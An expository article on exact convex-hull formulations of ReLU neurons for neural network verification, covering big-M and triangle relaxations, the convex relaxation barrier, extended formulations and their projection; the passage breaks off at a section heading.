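# Exact convex hulls of ReLU neurons in network verification: exponentially many constraints or auxiliary variables

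## The verification problem and why the standard relaxation is loose

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. The set is usually infinite, so testing inputs one at a time can find failures but cannot rule them out. A verifier (the program that attempts the proof) has to bound the network's output over the whole set at once. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, because a change to the pixels too small for a person to care about can change their answer. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that a standard classifier labels a Siberian husky and, after a slight targeted change, a wallaby.

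A ReLU network is built from layers of units called neurons. A neuron takes a vector x of n inputs and computes its pre-activation f(x) = w·x + b, where training has fixed the weights w and the bias b. Its output is y = max(0, f(x)), where max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. So a neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, passing its pre-activation through unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer is normally linear. If it were known which neurons were on and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear function of its input and verification would be easy, but N neurons have up to 2^N on-off patterns.

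Write F for the network as a whole and X for the set of inputs. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, put the verification problem as a maximisation. Given a vector c and a number β, is

V = max { c·F(x) : x in X }

at most β? For an image classifier, X could be all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most ε, and c·F(x) the score of one wrong class minus the score of the right one. If V is below 0, no image in X scores higher for that wrong class than for the right one, and the verifier moves on to the next wrong class. If V is above 0, the image that attains it is an adversarial example, meaning a slightly altered input that the network gets wrong.

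Without the ReLUs, this would be a linear program, in which a linear function is maximised subject to linear inequalities, and solvers handle very large ones. With the ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*), so no known method is fast on every instance. The usual approach is to compute an upper bound on V instead, using a relaxation, which replaces the set of true input-output pairs with a larger, simpler set that contains all of them. Maximising over the larger set gives a value V_R ≥ V, so if V_R ≤ β, then V ≤ β and the property holds.

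The reverse inference fails when V ≤ β < V_R. The property is then true, but the relaxation cannot prove it because the relaxed set includes a point that pushes V_R above β and that the network never produces. A verifier that uses only a relaxation is therefore sound (it never certifies a false property) but incomplete (it leaves some true ones undecided). How many it leaves undecided depends on how much larger the relaxed set is than the exact set.

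The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its points and is the smallest convex set that contains them. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, so no convex relaxation can give a tighter bound than the hull. Projection drops some of the variables, so a pair (x, y) lies in the projection of a set of triples if the set contains (x, y, z) for some z. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be integers, here 0 or 1. Its linear relaxation lets those variables take any value from 0 to 1. Branch and bound solves mixed-integer programs exactly by splitting the problem into cases, such as one neuron being on or off, and bounding each case with a relaxation. It discards the cases that the bound settles and splits the rest again.

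The convex hull of an entire network would settle every question of this kind, but computing it is at least as hard as the verification problem. Most methods instead relax one neuron at a time and combine the relaxations.

### From big-M to the triangle

Suppose a neuron's inputs lie in a known box L ≤ x ≤ U, and let M⁻ and M⁺ be the smallest and largest values of f over that box. Both are easy to compute by setting each input to the end of its interval that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest (for M⁻) or largest (for M⁺). The neuron is always on if M⁻ ≥ 0 and always off if M⁺ ≤ 0. In either case it is linear over the box, so only unstable neurons, those with M⁻ < 0 < M⁺, need a relaxation.

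The big-M formulation describes an unstable neuron exactly with one on-off variable z:

y ≥ f(x)

y ≥ 0

y ≤ f(x) − M⁻(1 − z)

y ≤ M⁺z

L ≤ x ≤ U, with z equal to 0 or 1

When z = 0, the last bound on y becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and, by the first line, f(x) ≤ 0, which means the neuron is off. When z = 1, the third line becomes y ≤ f(x), so y = f(x) and the neuron is on. In each case the constants are large enough to make the other upper bound redundant, hence the name.

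Now let z take any value between 0 and 1. What is left once z is gone? Bunel and colleagues do the elimination in three steps. For a given x, the relaxed constraints permit any y up to the smaller of f(x) − M⁻(1 − z) and M⁺z. As z grows, the first of these falls (M⁻ is negative) and the second rises, so the most generous choice of z is the one that makes them equal:

z = (f(x) − M⁻) / (M⁺ − M⁻)

This value always lies between 0 and 1, because f(x) lies between M⁻ and M⁺. Putting it back into y ≤ M⁺z gives

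y ≤ M⁺ (f(x) − M⁻) / (M⁺ − M⁻)

This inequality, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ f(x), gives the triangle relaxation. With f(x) on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical, it is the triangle with corners (M⁻, 0), (0, 0) and (M⁺, M⁺). The ReLU's graph forms the two lower sides, and the new inequality gives the upper side. The relaxation is also called the Planet relaxation, after the verifier in which Rüdiger Ehlers introduced it in 2017, or the Δ-relaxation. Anyone copying the formula into code should check the offset in the numerator, because Huchette and colleagues print the upper line without the "− M⁻". Taken literally, their version excludes every point except those with f(x) = 0.

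Verifiers still build on the triangle. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) starts from the same mixed-integer program and eliminates z in the same way. According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), state-of-the-art tools keep the triangle's upper line and replace its two lower sides with a single line y ≥ αf(x), tuning the slope α between 0 and 1. This is looser than the triangle for any fixed α, but it lets tools propagate bounds through the network by substitution, without a linear-programming solver. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), which describes a component of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's 2025 competition, also cites the Planet relaxation for bounding ReLUs. Branch and bound handles the properties that a single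 relaxation cannot certify.

### Exact in f(x) and y, loose in x and y

The literature calls the triangle "optimal" and also calls it weak, and both are correct. They refer to different variables.

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) uses two grades of strength for a mixed-integer formulation. A formulation is sharp if its linear relaxation, projected onto the original variables, equals the convex hull of the set it models. It is ideal if every corner point of the relaxation has its on-off variables at 0 or 1. Every ideal formulation is sharp, but a sharp formulation need not be ideal.

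For a ReLU with a single input v, the relaxed big-M constraints define a tetrahedron in the variables (v, y, z), with corners (M⁻, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (M⁺, M⁺, 1). Every corner has z at 0 or 1, so the formulation is ideal. The tetrahedron's projection onto (v, y) is the triangle, which is the exact convex hull of the ReLU's graph.

A neuron has n inputs, however, and v stands for f(x) = w·x + b. The relevant set is therefore the graph of the neuron in (x, y), and its convex hull over the input box is the single-neuron hull. Big-M is not sharp for this set. Its upper bounds on y depend on x only through f(x), so two inputs with the same f(x) get the same range of y, wherever they are in the box.

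Anderson and colleagues show the effect on a neuron with two inputs:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1

Here M⁻ = −1.5 and M⁺ = 0.5, and the triangle's upper line is y ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂). At x = (1, 0) the pre-activation is −0.5, so the neuron's true output is 0. The big-M relaxation allows y = 0.25 there, with z = 0.5. The neuron satisfies y ≤ 0.5x₂ at all four corners of the square, and because its output is a convex function of x, the inequality holds on the whole square. The single-neuron hull therefore allows only y = 0 at (1, 0).

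The value 0.25 comes from averaging in the variables (f(x), y), where (−0.5, 0.25) is halfway between (−1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce those two points, and their average is (0.5, 0.5), where y = 0.25 does belong to the single-neuron hull. The triangle relaxation also allows y = 0.25 at (1, 0) because (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same pre-activation. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call pre-activation variables a "devil in disguise" because they are the fewest variables that capture the ReLU, but using them discards which input produced the total.

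A gap of 0.25 can prevent a verifier from proving a true property. Suppose the network's output is y − 0.5x₂, where x₂ can reach the last layer through a neuron that is always on and so needs no relaxation. The true maximum over the square is 0, but the maximum over the triangle relaxation is 0.25, attained at (1, 0). A verifier that uses the triangle relaxation therefore cannot prove that the output never exceeds 0.1, while one that uses the single-neuron hull can.

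The example is typical of corners. A corner of a box is not an average of other points in the box, so at each corner the single-neuron hull contains only the true value of y. The triangle's upper line meets the ReLU only where f(x) equals M⁻ or M⁺, which happens at two of the 2ⁿ corners if no weight is zero.

The error also has no upper limit. Anderson and colleagues take an even number n of inputs, each between −γ and γ, and let f(x) be their sum. Then M⁻ = −γn, M⁺ = γn, and the triangle's upper line is y ≤ (f(x) + γn)/2. At the corner x = γ·(1, −1, …, 1, −1), the terms cancel and f(x) = 0. The single-neuron hull allows only y = 0 there, while the triangle allows any y from 0 to γn/2. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues state the general result that the gap can grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

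Part of this growth only reflects scale, since doubling γ doubles every quantity here. As a fraction of the neuron's largest possible output, γn, the gap is one half for every n and γ. That is still a large gap, because the input at this corner determines the output exactly, while the relaxation allows outputs across half of the neuron's range.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Looseness in one neuron might fade over a whole network, or it might compound, because the bounds on one layer are used to compute the relaxation of the next. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) set out to measure this effect in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. By then there were many fast verifiers, each with its own way of choosing bounding lines. The paper gives theoretical and experimental evidence that choosing better lines would not close the gap between relaxed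 and exact verification.

Salman and colleagues define a framework of layer-wise convex relaxations. Each activation function is bounded separately, with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over an interval of possible pre-activations, while the linear maps between layers stay exact. For ReLU networks, the tightest relaxation in the framework for given pre-activation intervals is the linear program that uses the full triangle at every unstable neuron. They then show that Lagrangian duality does not tighten this bound. A Lagrangian dual moves constraints into the objective with multipliers, and any choice of multipliers yields a valid bound. The dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimum as the relaxed problem. More surprisingly, so does the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem.

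For the experiments, they solved this best-case linear program in full, which is impractical in production. Working layer by layer, they solved two linear programs per hidden neuron to find its smallest and largest pre-activations, then one for each wrong class to determine the verification result. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. They compared the results with those of a fast greedy method from the same framework, PGD (a gradient-based attack that searches for adversarial examples) and an exact mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per problem.

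The table shows robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change of at most ε per pixel. Attacks give lower bounds on this error, and proofs give upper bounds. All four rows are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST data set.

| Training | ε | PGD attack (at least) | Exact solver | Triangle everywhere (at most) | Greedy method (at most) |
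|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the third row, using the tightest relaxation in the framework lowers the bound by about ten percentage points. Yet the exact solver proved at least 65.6% of the images safe, while the triangle relaxation proved only 38.4%. The exact solver therefore verified more than a quarter of the test set that no choice of bounding lines within the framework could verify.

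A second experiment estimated the largest ε at which an image has no adversarial example. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the largest ε that the relaxations could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the ε at which PGD found an attack. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. These ratios are weaker evidence than the table because they rest on only ten images per data set, and because PGD can miss adversarial examples, which inflates the ratios just as a loose relaxation does.

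The last row of the table is the exception, with the triangle relaxation within three percentage points of the exact answer. That network was trained with a bound from the relaxation as part of its objective, so the size of the gap depends on the network as well as on the method. Training this way can shrink the gap, but the network's ordinary test error was higher, at 4.09% against 3.33% for the adversarially trained network at the same ε. It is also not an option for someone who has to verify a finished network.

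The barrier applies to methods that relax each activation function separately from the linear map before it, over given intervals for the pre-activations. These include the fast propagation methods of the time (Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN and DeepPoly) and the dual methods of Wong and Kolter and of Dvijotham and colleagues. The barrier does not apply to exact solvers, hybrids that add branch and bound, or verifiers that use a bound on how fast the network's output can change. It also does not apply to semidefinite relaxations, which replace the ReLU with quadratic constraints and can capture how neurons in one layer interact, or to relaxations that treat the ReLU and the linear map before it as one object. Salman and colleagues give the work of Anderson and colleagues as an example of the last kind.

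That last exclusion is easy to miss because Huchette and colleagues call the limit the "single-neuron barrier", which is misleading. The limit they describe is that of the best formulation in one variable. The single-neuron hull in (x, y) also deals with one neuron at a time, but it is not subject to that limit. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built their verifiers on that observation.

The 2019 networks were small, and verifiers have since become far more capable, largely by running branch and bound on graphics processors. The barrier remains because it is a theorem about a class of relaxations. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still cites it as the reason to bound several neurons jointly, but proposes doing so for only a few selected neurons to limit running time. *(DNN)²* (2026) replaces linear programming with a more computationally demanding matrix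 relaxation, which matched the exact answer on 95% of instances in a test with 100 ReLU networks.

### Many inequalities or many variables

The single-neuron hull is the more modest way past the barrier, since it keeps linear programming and still treats neurons one at a time, but it is hard to write down. The triangle needs three inequalities however many inputs the neuron has, whereas the hull must be exact at all 2ⁿ corners of the input box, and describing it takes either exponentially many constraints or auxiliary variables.

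An exact formulation can use extra variables. This extended formulation gives each neuron its own copy of its inputs and then needs only a number of inequalities proportional to n. The added variables are manageable for one neuron, but Anderson and colleagues count roughly as many across a whole network as it has connections, rather than neurons. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the size in the table above, needs 984 continuous variables under big-M and 89,384 under the extended formulation.

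A projected formulation instead drops the copies and keeps only x, y and at most the single variable z, but the number of inequalities can be exponential in n. If z is kept, each subset of the inputs with non-zero weight gives one inequality, and under mild conditions none is redundant. A neuron in the second hidden layer of that same network would need 2¹⁰⁰ inequalities, about 10³⁰, which no solver can store. To use a projected formulation, the solver must therefore be able to find the few inequalities that matter at a given point without listing the rest. An extended formulation requires it to handle the extra variables in every linear program it solves.

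## Writing the exact hull with auxiliary variables

Adding variables to a description can make it exponentially shorter. The standard small example is the cross-polytope, the set of points x in n dimensions that satisfy

|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1

In two dimensions this is a square standing on one corner, and in three it is an octahedron. Absolute values are not linear, so a linear program has to spell the condition out with every combination of signs:

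±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± xₙ ≤ 1

That makes 2ⁿ inequalities. Vielma's *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques* (2012) points out that each defines a different facet (a flat side of the highest dimension), so dropping any one enlarges the set.

Now give each coordinate an auxiliary variable tᵢ and write instead

−tᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ tᵢ, for each i

t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ = 1

If x and some t satisfy these constraints, the absolute values of the xᵢ add up to at most 1, because each |xᵢ| is at most tᵢ and the tᵢ sum to 1. Conversely, if x lies in the cross-polytope, setting tᵢ = |xᵢ| and adding the remainder, 1 − Σ|xᵢ|, to t₁ gives a valid t. The projection onto x is therefore the cross-polytope. For n = 100, 200 inequalities and one equation replace about 10³⁰ inequalities.

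Choosing one of the two bounds xᵢ ≤ tᵢ and −xᵢ ≤ tᵢ for each i and adding the chosen bounds gives one of the 2ⁿ sign patterns. The extended formulation lists only the n pairs of bounds, while the projected one lists every way of combining them. *Extended Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization* (Kaibel, 2011) gives the geometric version for n = 4, where the cross-polytope has 16 facets but is the projection of a simplex with only 8. The 16 facets come from lower-dimensional faces of the simplex, which need no inequalities of their own. *Extended formulations in combinatorial optimization* (Conforti, Cornuéjols and Zambelli, 2013) surveys similar cases.

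The cross-polytope is the convex hull of n line segments, the i-th running from −1 to 1 along axis i. The variable tᵢ is the weight on segment i when a point is written as a weighted average of points from these segments. For instance, (0.3, −0.5) is half of (0.6, 0) plus half of (0, −1), which corresponds to t = (0.5, 0.5). The auxiliary variables for a neuron can be interpreted in the same way.

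### A neuron as a choice between two polyhedra

A polyhedron is a set that finitely many linear inequalities describe. Disjunctive programming deals with unions of polyhedra, where a point has to satisfy at least one list of inequalities out of several. The graph of a ReLU neuron is such a union, with one polyhedron for each state:

Off: L ≤ x ≤ U, f(x) ≤ 0, y = 0

On: L ≤ x ≤ U, f(x) ≥ 0, y = f(x)

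The single-neuron hull contains all weighted averages of points from the two. Each polyhedron is convex, so averaging several off points only gives another off point, and likewise for on points. One point from each is therefore enough. Every (x, y) in the hull has the form

(x, y) = (1 − z)·(p, 0) + z·(q, f(q))

where p is an input at which the neuron is off, q is an input at which it is on, and z is a weight between 0 and 1.

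A linear program cannot use this equation as it stands, because it multiplies unknowns together. The remedy, which Vielma's survey credits to Balas and to Jeroslow and Lowe, is to treat the products themselves as the variables. Put x⁰ = (1 − z)p and x¹ = zq, and multiply each inequality by the matching weight. Then q ≤ U turns into x¹ ≤ Uz, and w·q + b ≥ 0 turns into w·x¹ + bz ≥ 0, both of which are linear. Doing this throughout gives the multiple-choice formulation:

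x = x⁰ + x¹

y = w·x¹ + bz

w·x⁰ + b(1 − z) ≤ 0

w·x¹ + bz ≥ 0

L(1 − z) ≤ x⁰ ≤ U(1 − z)

Lz ≤ x¹ ≤ Uz, with z equal to 0 or 1

The first line splits the input into an off share x⁰ and an on share x¹. The second computes the output from the on share alone, with the bias scaled by z, because the off share contributes 0. The third and fourth lines ensure that the neuron is off at p and on at q. The last two keep p and q inside the input box.

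The variables x⁰ and x¹ are scaled inputs, so calling them copies of the input, as people do, is slightly misleading. The input at which the neuron is on is x¹/z. This division is undefined when z = 0, but the last line then becomes 0 ≤ x¹ ≤ 0, so x¹ = 0, as it should. This step relies on the box being bounded. For unbounded polyhedra, the version in Vielma's survey requires that they all extend to infinity in the same directions.

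The construction works for any number of polyhedra. If they have f₁, f₂, …, f_q inequalities, the extended formulation has size f₁ + f₂ + … + f_q + q, according to Kaibel. The cross-polytope is a special case that needs no separate copies of the variables, because each of its segments uses a single coordinate and the share of segment i is therefore xᵢ. A neuron does need the copies, because both of its states use every input and the program has to record how each input is split between them.

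The formulation is ideal. When z is relaxed to the range from 0 to 1, any feasible point with z strictly in between is the average, with weights 1 − z and z, of two other feasible points. The first has z = 0, and its whole input is the off share x⁰/(1 − z). The second has z = 1, and its whole input is the on share x¹/z. A corner is never an average of two other feasible points, so no corner has a fractional z. The relaxation's projection onto (x, y) is therefore the single-neuron hull.

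### What the copies do at a corner of the box

In the running example, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 on the unit square, big-M allows an output of 0.25 at x = (1, 0), where the true output is 0. The multiple-choice formulation rules out 0.25 at that point.

The two shares of x₁ must add up to 1. The off share is at most 1 − z and the on share at most z, so both must equal their limits. The two shares of x₂ must add up to 0, and neither can be negative, so both are 0. So z determines the split, with x¹ = (z, 0). The fourth line becomes z − 1.5z ≥ 0, which holds only for z = 0, and the second line then gives y = 0.

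At x = (0.5, 0.5), by contrast, the split x⁰ = (0, 0), x¹ = (0.5, 0.5) with z = 0.5 is feasible and gives an output of 0.25, which the hull contains at that point.

The argument at (1, 0) applies at every corner of any box. At a corner, each input is at one end of its interval, so both of its shares must be at the same end of theirs. This gives x⁰ = (1 − z)x and x¹ = zx. The third and fourth lines become (1 − z)f(x) ≤ 0 and z·f(x) ≥ 0, and the output is y = z·f(x). If f(x) is negative, z must be 0, so y = 0. If f(x) is positive, z must be 1, so y = f(x). If f(x) = 0, then y = 0 for any z. The relaxation is therefore exact at all 2ⁿ corners without listing them.

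Away from the corners, the formulation implies the inequalities of the hull without containing them. For the running example, the missing inequality was y ≤ 0.5x₂. Writing x¹₁ and x¹₂ for the two components of the on share, it follows in three steps:

y = x¹₁ + x¹₂ − 1.5z

≤ x¹₂ − 0.5z, because x¹₁ ≤ z

≤ 0.5x¹₂, because x¹₂ ≤ z

≤ 0.5x₂, because the off share of x₂ is not negative

### Counting the variables

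The formulation is small for one neuron. Substituting x¹ = x − x⁰ removes one of the two copies, so a neuron with n inputs needs n extra continuous variables. There are 4n + 2 inequalities, which are the 2n bounds on each of x⁰ and x − x⁰ and the two sign conditions. These imply the bounds on z.

The trouble starts when many neurons read the same inputs. Each neuron has its own z and its own split, so no two neurons can share copies. Let m₀ be the number of network inputs and mᵢ the number of neurons in hidden layer i. If every neuron is unstable, Anderson and colleagues count

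m₀ + Σᵢ (mᵢ₋₁ + 1)·mᵢ

continuous variables for the whole network, against m₀ + Σᵢ mᵢ for big-M. In the network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which needs 89,384 variables against 984 for big-M, the first layer accounts for 785 × 100 = 78,500 and the second for 101 × 100 = 10,100. The number of on-off variables is 200 either way. Inequalities grow too, from four per neuron under big-M, or 800 in all, to 354,000, leaving aside the bounds on the network's inputs.

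A verifier needs copies only for non-zero connections from varying inputs into unstable neurons. A stable neuron is linear over its box, so it needs no copies. An input with zero weight needs none because its copy appears only in its own bounds, and eliminating it gives back Lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ. If an input's value is fixed, z determines its copy completely, so it needs no separate variable.

Convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers, benefit from this because each of their neurons reads only a small patch of the layer before. The larger of the two networks that Anderson and colleagues tested has two such layers followed by a dense layer, in which every neuron reads every output of the layer before. The layer sizes they print give these counts, again with every neuron unstable:

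| Hidden layer | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Copies | Copies if fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 2,704 | 16 | 43,264 | 2,119,936 |
| Second convolution | 800 | 256 | 204,800 | 2,163,200 |
| Dense | 100 | 800 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 3,604 | | 328,064 | 4,363,136 |

Local connections cut the number of copies about thirteenfold, but the extended formulation still has 332,452 continuous variables, compared with 4,388 for big-M. Convolutional layers also reuse the same weights at every position in the image, but this does not reduce the number of copies, because each connection needs its own. The first layer, for example, needs 43,264 copies even though it has only 256 distinct weights.

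### How small an exact formulation can be

No construction can use far fewer inequalities. *Smallest Compact Formulation for the Permutahedron* (Goemans, 2014) gives a short proof for any polyhedron P and any extended formulation Q of P. The proof uses faces, which include corners, edges and so on up to facets.

Take a face of P. The points of Q that project onto it form a face of Q, and different faces of P give different faces of Q, so Q has at least as many faces as P. Each face of Q is the place where some subset of its inequalities holds with equality. With t inequalities there are only 2ᵗ subsets. If P has F faces, then F ≤ 2ᵗ, and so

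t ≥ log₂ F

Every corner of the input box gives a corner of the single-neuron hull, so F is at least 2ⁿ and any extended formulation needs at least n inequalities.

Goemans cites a result from Fiorini and colleagues that doubles this bound. They show that every extended formulation of the n-dimensional hypercube needs at least 2n inequalities, as many as the hypercube's usual description has. An input box is a stretched hypercube, and any extended formulation of the single-neuron hull also gives one for the box after projecting out y as well. An exact formulation of the hull therefore needs at least 2n inequalities. The multiple-choice formulation has 4n + 2, only a little over twice that number.

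These bounds count only inequalities. The variables also add to a linear-programming solver's work, and it is less settled how many are needed. Eliminating k variables from m inequalities produces new inequalities that each combine at most k + 1 of the old ones, so there are at most m^(k+1) of them. Vielma's survey uses a count of this kind on a set with 2ⁿ⁺¹ facets to show that a sharp formulation with two on-off variables and any fixed number of continuous ones needs a number of inequalities that grows faster than every power of n.

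The same count applies to a neuron. Its projected formulation in x, y and z has at least 2ⁿ inequalities, none of them redundant, so

k ≥ n / log₂ m − 1

For a neuron with 784 inputs and the 3,138 inequalities of the multiple-choice formulation, this gives at least 67 auxiliary variables. This is far fewer than the 784 copies, so the argument does not show that all of them are necessary. However, an exact formulation with a similar number of inequalities cannot use only a few auxiliary variables, which is why formulations that do are looser.

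### Exact for each neuron, not for the network

To model a whole network, a verifier combines the formulations of all its neurons, using the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next. Anderson and colleagues warn that the combined formulation is not necessarily ideal even if each neuron's formulation is, and two neurons are enough to show this.

Let a single input x range from −1 to 1, and let

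y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x)

The identity y₁ − y₂ = x holds for every x. Each neuron has only one input, so the triangle is already its exact hull, and at x = 0 each hull allows any output from 0 to 0.5. The relaxation therefore allows y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0 at x = 0, which violates the identity by 0.5. The convex hull of the true points (x, y₁, y₂) excludes that combination, because all true points and their averages satisfy the identity.

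The failure arises because the constraints tie each neuron's shares to x but not to the other neuron's shares. To reach y₁ = 0.5, the first neuron's shares must represent x = 0 as half of −1 and half of 1. The second neuron reaches y₂ = 0 by putting all the weight on x = 0 itself. Each split is valid for its own neuron, but no single mixture of true points yields both outputs.

The combined formulation is also no longer ideal. Over its relaxation, y₁ − y₂ − x reaches its maximum of 0.5 only at x = 0, y₁ = 0.5, y₂ = 0, where the first neuron's on-off variable must equal 0.5. A linear program over a bounded polyhedron attains its maximum at a corner, so the relaxation has a corner with a fractional on-off variable.

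Treating the whole network as one disjunction, with one polyhedron for each on-off pattern of all the neurons, would fix this. Balas's construction still applies and gives an ideal formulation. But Huchette and colleagues note that it needs exponentially many polyhedra, up to 2²⁰⁰ for the network with 200 hidden neurons, each with its own copy of the variables. Vielma's survey describes the same trade-off for mixed-integer models in general, and calls the choice of which parts to model together "crucial and non-trivial". Modelling each neuron separately keeps the formulation small. Strong formulations of the individual neurons are still worthwhile, since Anderson and colleagues observe that, at similar size, stronger parts usually make the whole model solve faster.

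### Why these programs often solve slowly

Because the network formulation is not ideal, exact verification still needs branch and bound, which solves one linear program after another. The time it takes to solve each program matters at least as much as the program's tightness.

Formulations with copies of the variables were considered slow even before they were used on neural networks. According to *Small and Strong Formulations for Unions of Convex Sets* (Vielma, 2017), convex-hull formulations are usually much slower than big-M even though they are only moderately larger. For neural networks, they are much larger. On the convolutional network in the table, the commercial solver Gurobi could not solve even the linear relaxation of the extended formulation within 30 minutes, though on a smaller network the extended formulation beat big-M.

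Size explains part of this. The other commonly suspected cause is degeneracy, which affects the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs inside branch and bound. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible set and identifies each corner by a list of n inequalities that hold with equality there, where n is the number of variables. A corner is degenerate if more than n inequalities hold with equality there. Several lists then describe the same corner, and the algorithm can spend many steps exchanging one list for another without moving or improving the bound.

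Every corner of the multiple-choice formulation is degenerate. When z = 0, the on share is zero, and all 2n of its bounds hold with equality, as does the fourth line of the formulation. That gives 2n + 1 equalities, although n + 1 would be enough to fix x¹ and z. When z = 1, the same happens to the off share. These two cases cover every corner, because the corners of an ideal formulation all have z at 0 or 1. The degeneracy increases with the number of inputs to the neuron. It occurs because the constraints form one block for each share, linked only by z and the sum x⁰ + x¹, so fixing z at 0 or 1 reduces one block to a single point.

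It is uncertain how much of the slowness this explains. Vielma's 2017 paper attributes the explanation to folklore among people who work on mixed-integer programming, and Anderson and colleagues say only that degeneracy is the likely cause. The effect is also hard to predict for a particular network. Vielma's survey cautions that the best formulation can depend strongly on the problem's structure or even its data, and notes that it is often easy to build several formulations and run a preliminary test.

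Eliminating the copies x⁰ and x¹ by projection leaves a formulation in x, y and z that is still ideal, because every corner of the projection is the image of a corner of the original. It is difficult to work out which inequalities make up the projected formulation.

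## Writing the exact hull without copies of the inputs

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes a variable from a system of linear inequalities without changing which values of the other variables are possible. Joseph Fourier proposed it in 1826, and Theodore Motzkin rediscovered it in 1936. Solving each inequality that contains the variable t for t gives either a lower or an upper bound on t. For given values of the other variables, a suitable t exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds any upper bound. The method therefore replaces the inequalities containing t with one inequality for each pair of a lower and an upper bound, which requires the lower bound to be at most the upper bound. Inequalities without t stay as they are.

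One such step, which removes z from the big-M constraints, gives the triangle's upper line. In general, eliminating a variable with p lower and q upper bounds produces p·q inequalities, many of them usually redundant, and the next step starts from the enlarged system. Applying the method mechanically to a neuron with hundreds of inputs would therefore be infeasible. But the extended formulation is regular enough for Anderson and colleagues to do the elimination by hand.

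### Two choices for each input

The off share is whatever the on share leaves over, so substitute x⁰ = x − x¹. The multiple-choice formulation becomes

y = w·x¹ + bz

y ≥ f(x)

y ≥ 0

Lᵢz ≤ x¹ᵢ ≤ Uᵢz, for each i

xᵢ − Uᵢ(1 − z) ≤ x¹ᵢ ≤ xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − z), for each i

The second line restates the earlier condition on the off share, because w·x⁰ + b(1 − z) equals f(x) − y.

Suppose for now that all weights are positive. Each x¹ᵢ has two upper bounds: Uᵢz, the limit on the on share, and xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − z), which keeps the off share from being too small. The equation for y implies y ≤ w·x¹ + bz. Eliminating x¹₁ turns this inequality into two, one for each upper bound on x¹₁, and eliminating x¹₂ turns those two into four. After n steps there are 2ⁿ upper bounds on y, one for each way of choosing one of the two bounds for every input.

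The elimination produces two other kinds of inequality, and neither adds anything. Pairing the bounds on x¹ᵢ with each other gives only Lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ and 0 ≤ z ≤ 1. The other half of the equation, y ≥ w·x¹ + bz, gives 2ⁿ lower bounds on y, all redundant. To see why, take the one that uses xᵢ − Uᵢ(1 − z) for the inputs in some set I and Lᵢz for the rest. Let r be the pre-activation at the corner where the inputs in I are at their upper ends and the others at their lower ends. The inequality then reads

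y ≥ rz − Σ(i∈I) wᵢ(Uᵢ − xᵢ)

where Σ(i∈I) adds up over the inputs in I. If r ≤ 0, the right side is at most 0, so y ≥ 0 already implies it. If r > 0, the right side is largest at z = 1. There it equals f(x) with the inputs outside I lowered to Lᵢ, which is at most f(x), so y ≥ f(x) implies it.

A negative weight only swaps the roles of the two ends of the interval. Write L′ᵢ for the end at which wᵢxᵢ is smallest and U′ᵢ for the end at which it is largest, so that M⁻ = f(L′) and M⁺ = f(U′). An input with zero weight offers no choice and contributes only its own bounds. What remains is the formulation of Anderson and colleagues:

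y ≤ Σ(i∈I) wᵢ(xᵢ − L′ᵢ(1 − z)) + (b + Σ(i∉I) wᵢU′ᵢ)z, for every set I of inputs with non-zero weight

y ≥ f(x)

y ≥ 0

L ≤ x ≤ U, with z equal to 0 or 1

The family includes the two upper bounds of big-M. The right side is f(x) − M⁻(1 − z) when I contains every input with non-zero weight, and M⁺z when I is empty. The exact formulation is therefore big-M plus 2ᵈ − 2 further inequalities, where d is the number of non-zero weights.

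Both formulations put an upper bound on y by adding one term per input, either wᵢ(xᵢ − L′ᵢ(1 − z)) or wᵢU′ᵢz. Big-M adds up the terms of the first type, adds up those of the second type, and takes the smaller total. The exact formulation takes the smaller term for each input and then adds. A sum of minima is never larger than the minimum of the sums, and it is strictly smaller whenever the first type is smaller for some inputs and the second type is smaller for others. A solver can use the family of constraints because choosing the smaller term for each input finds the tightest constraint at a given point without listing the others.

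### Why no member can go

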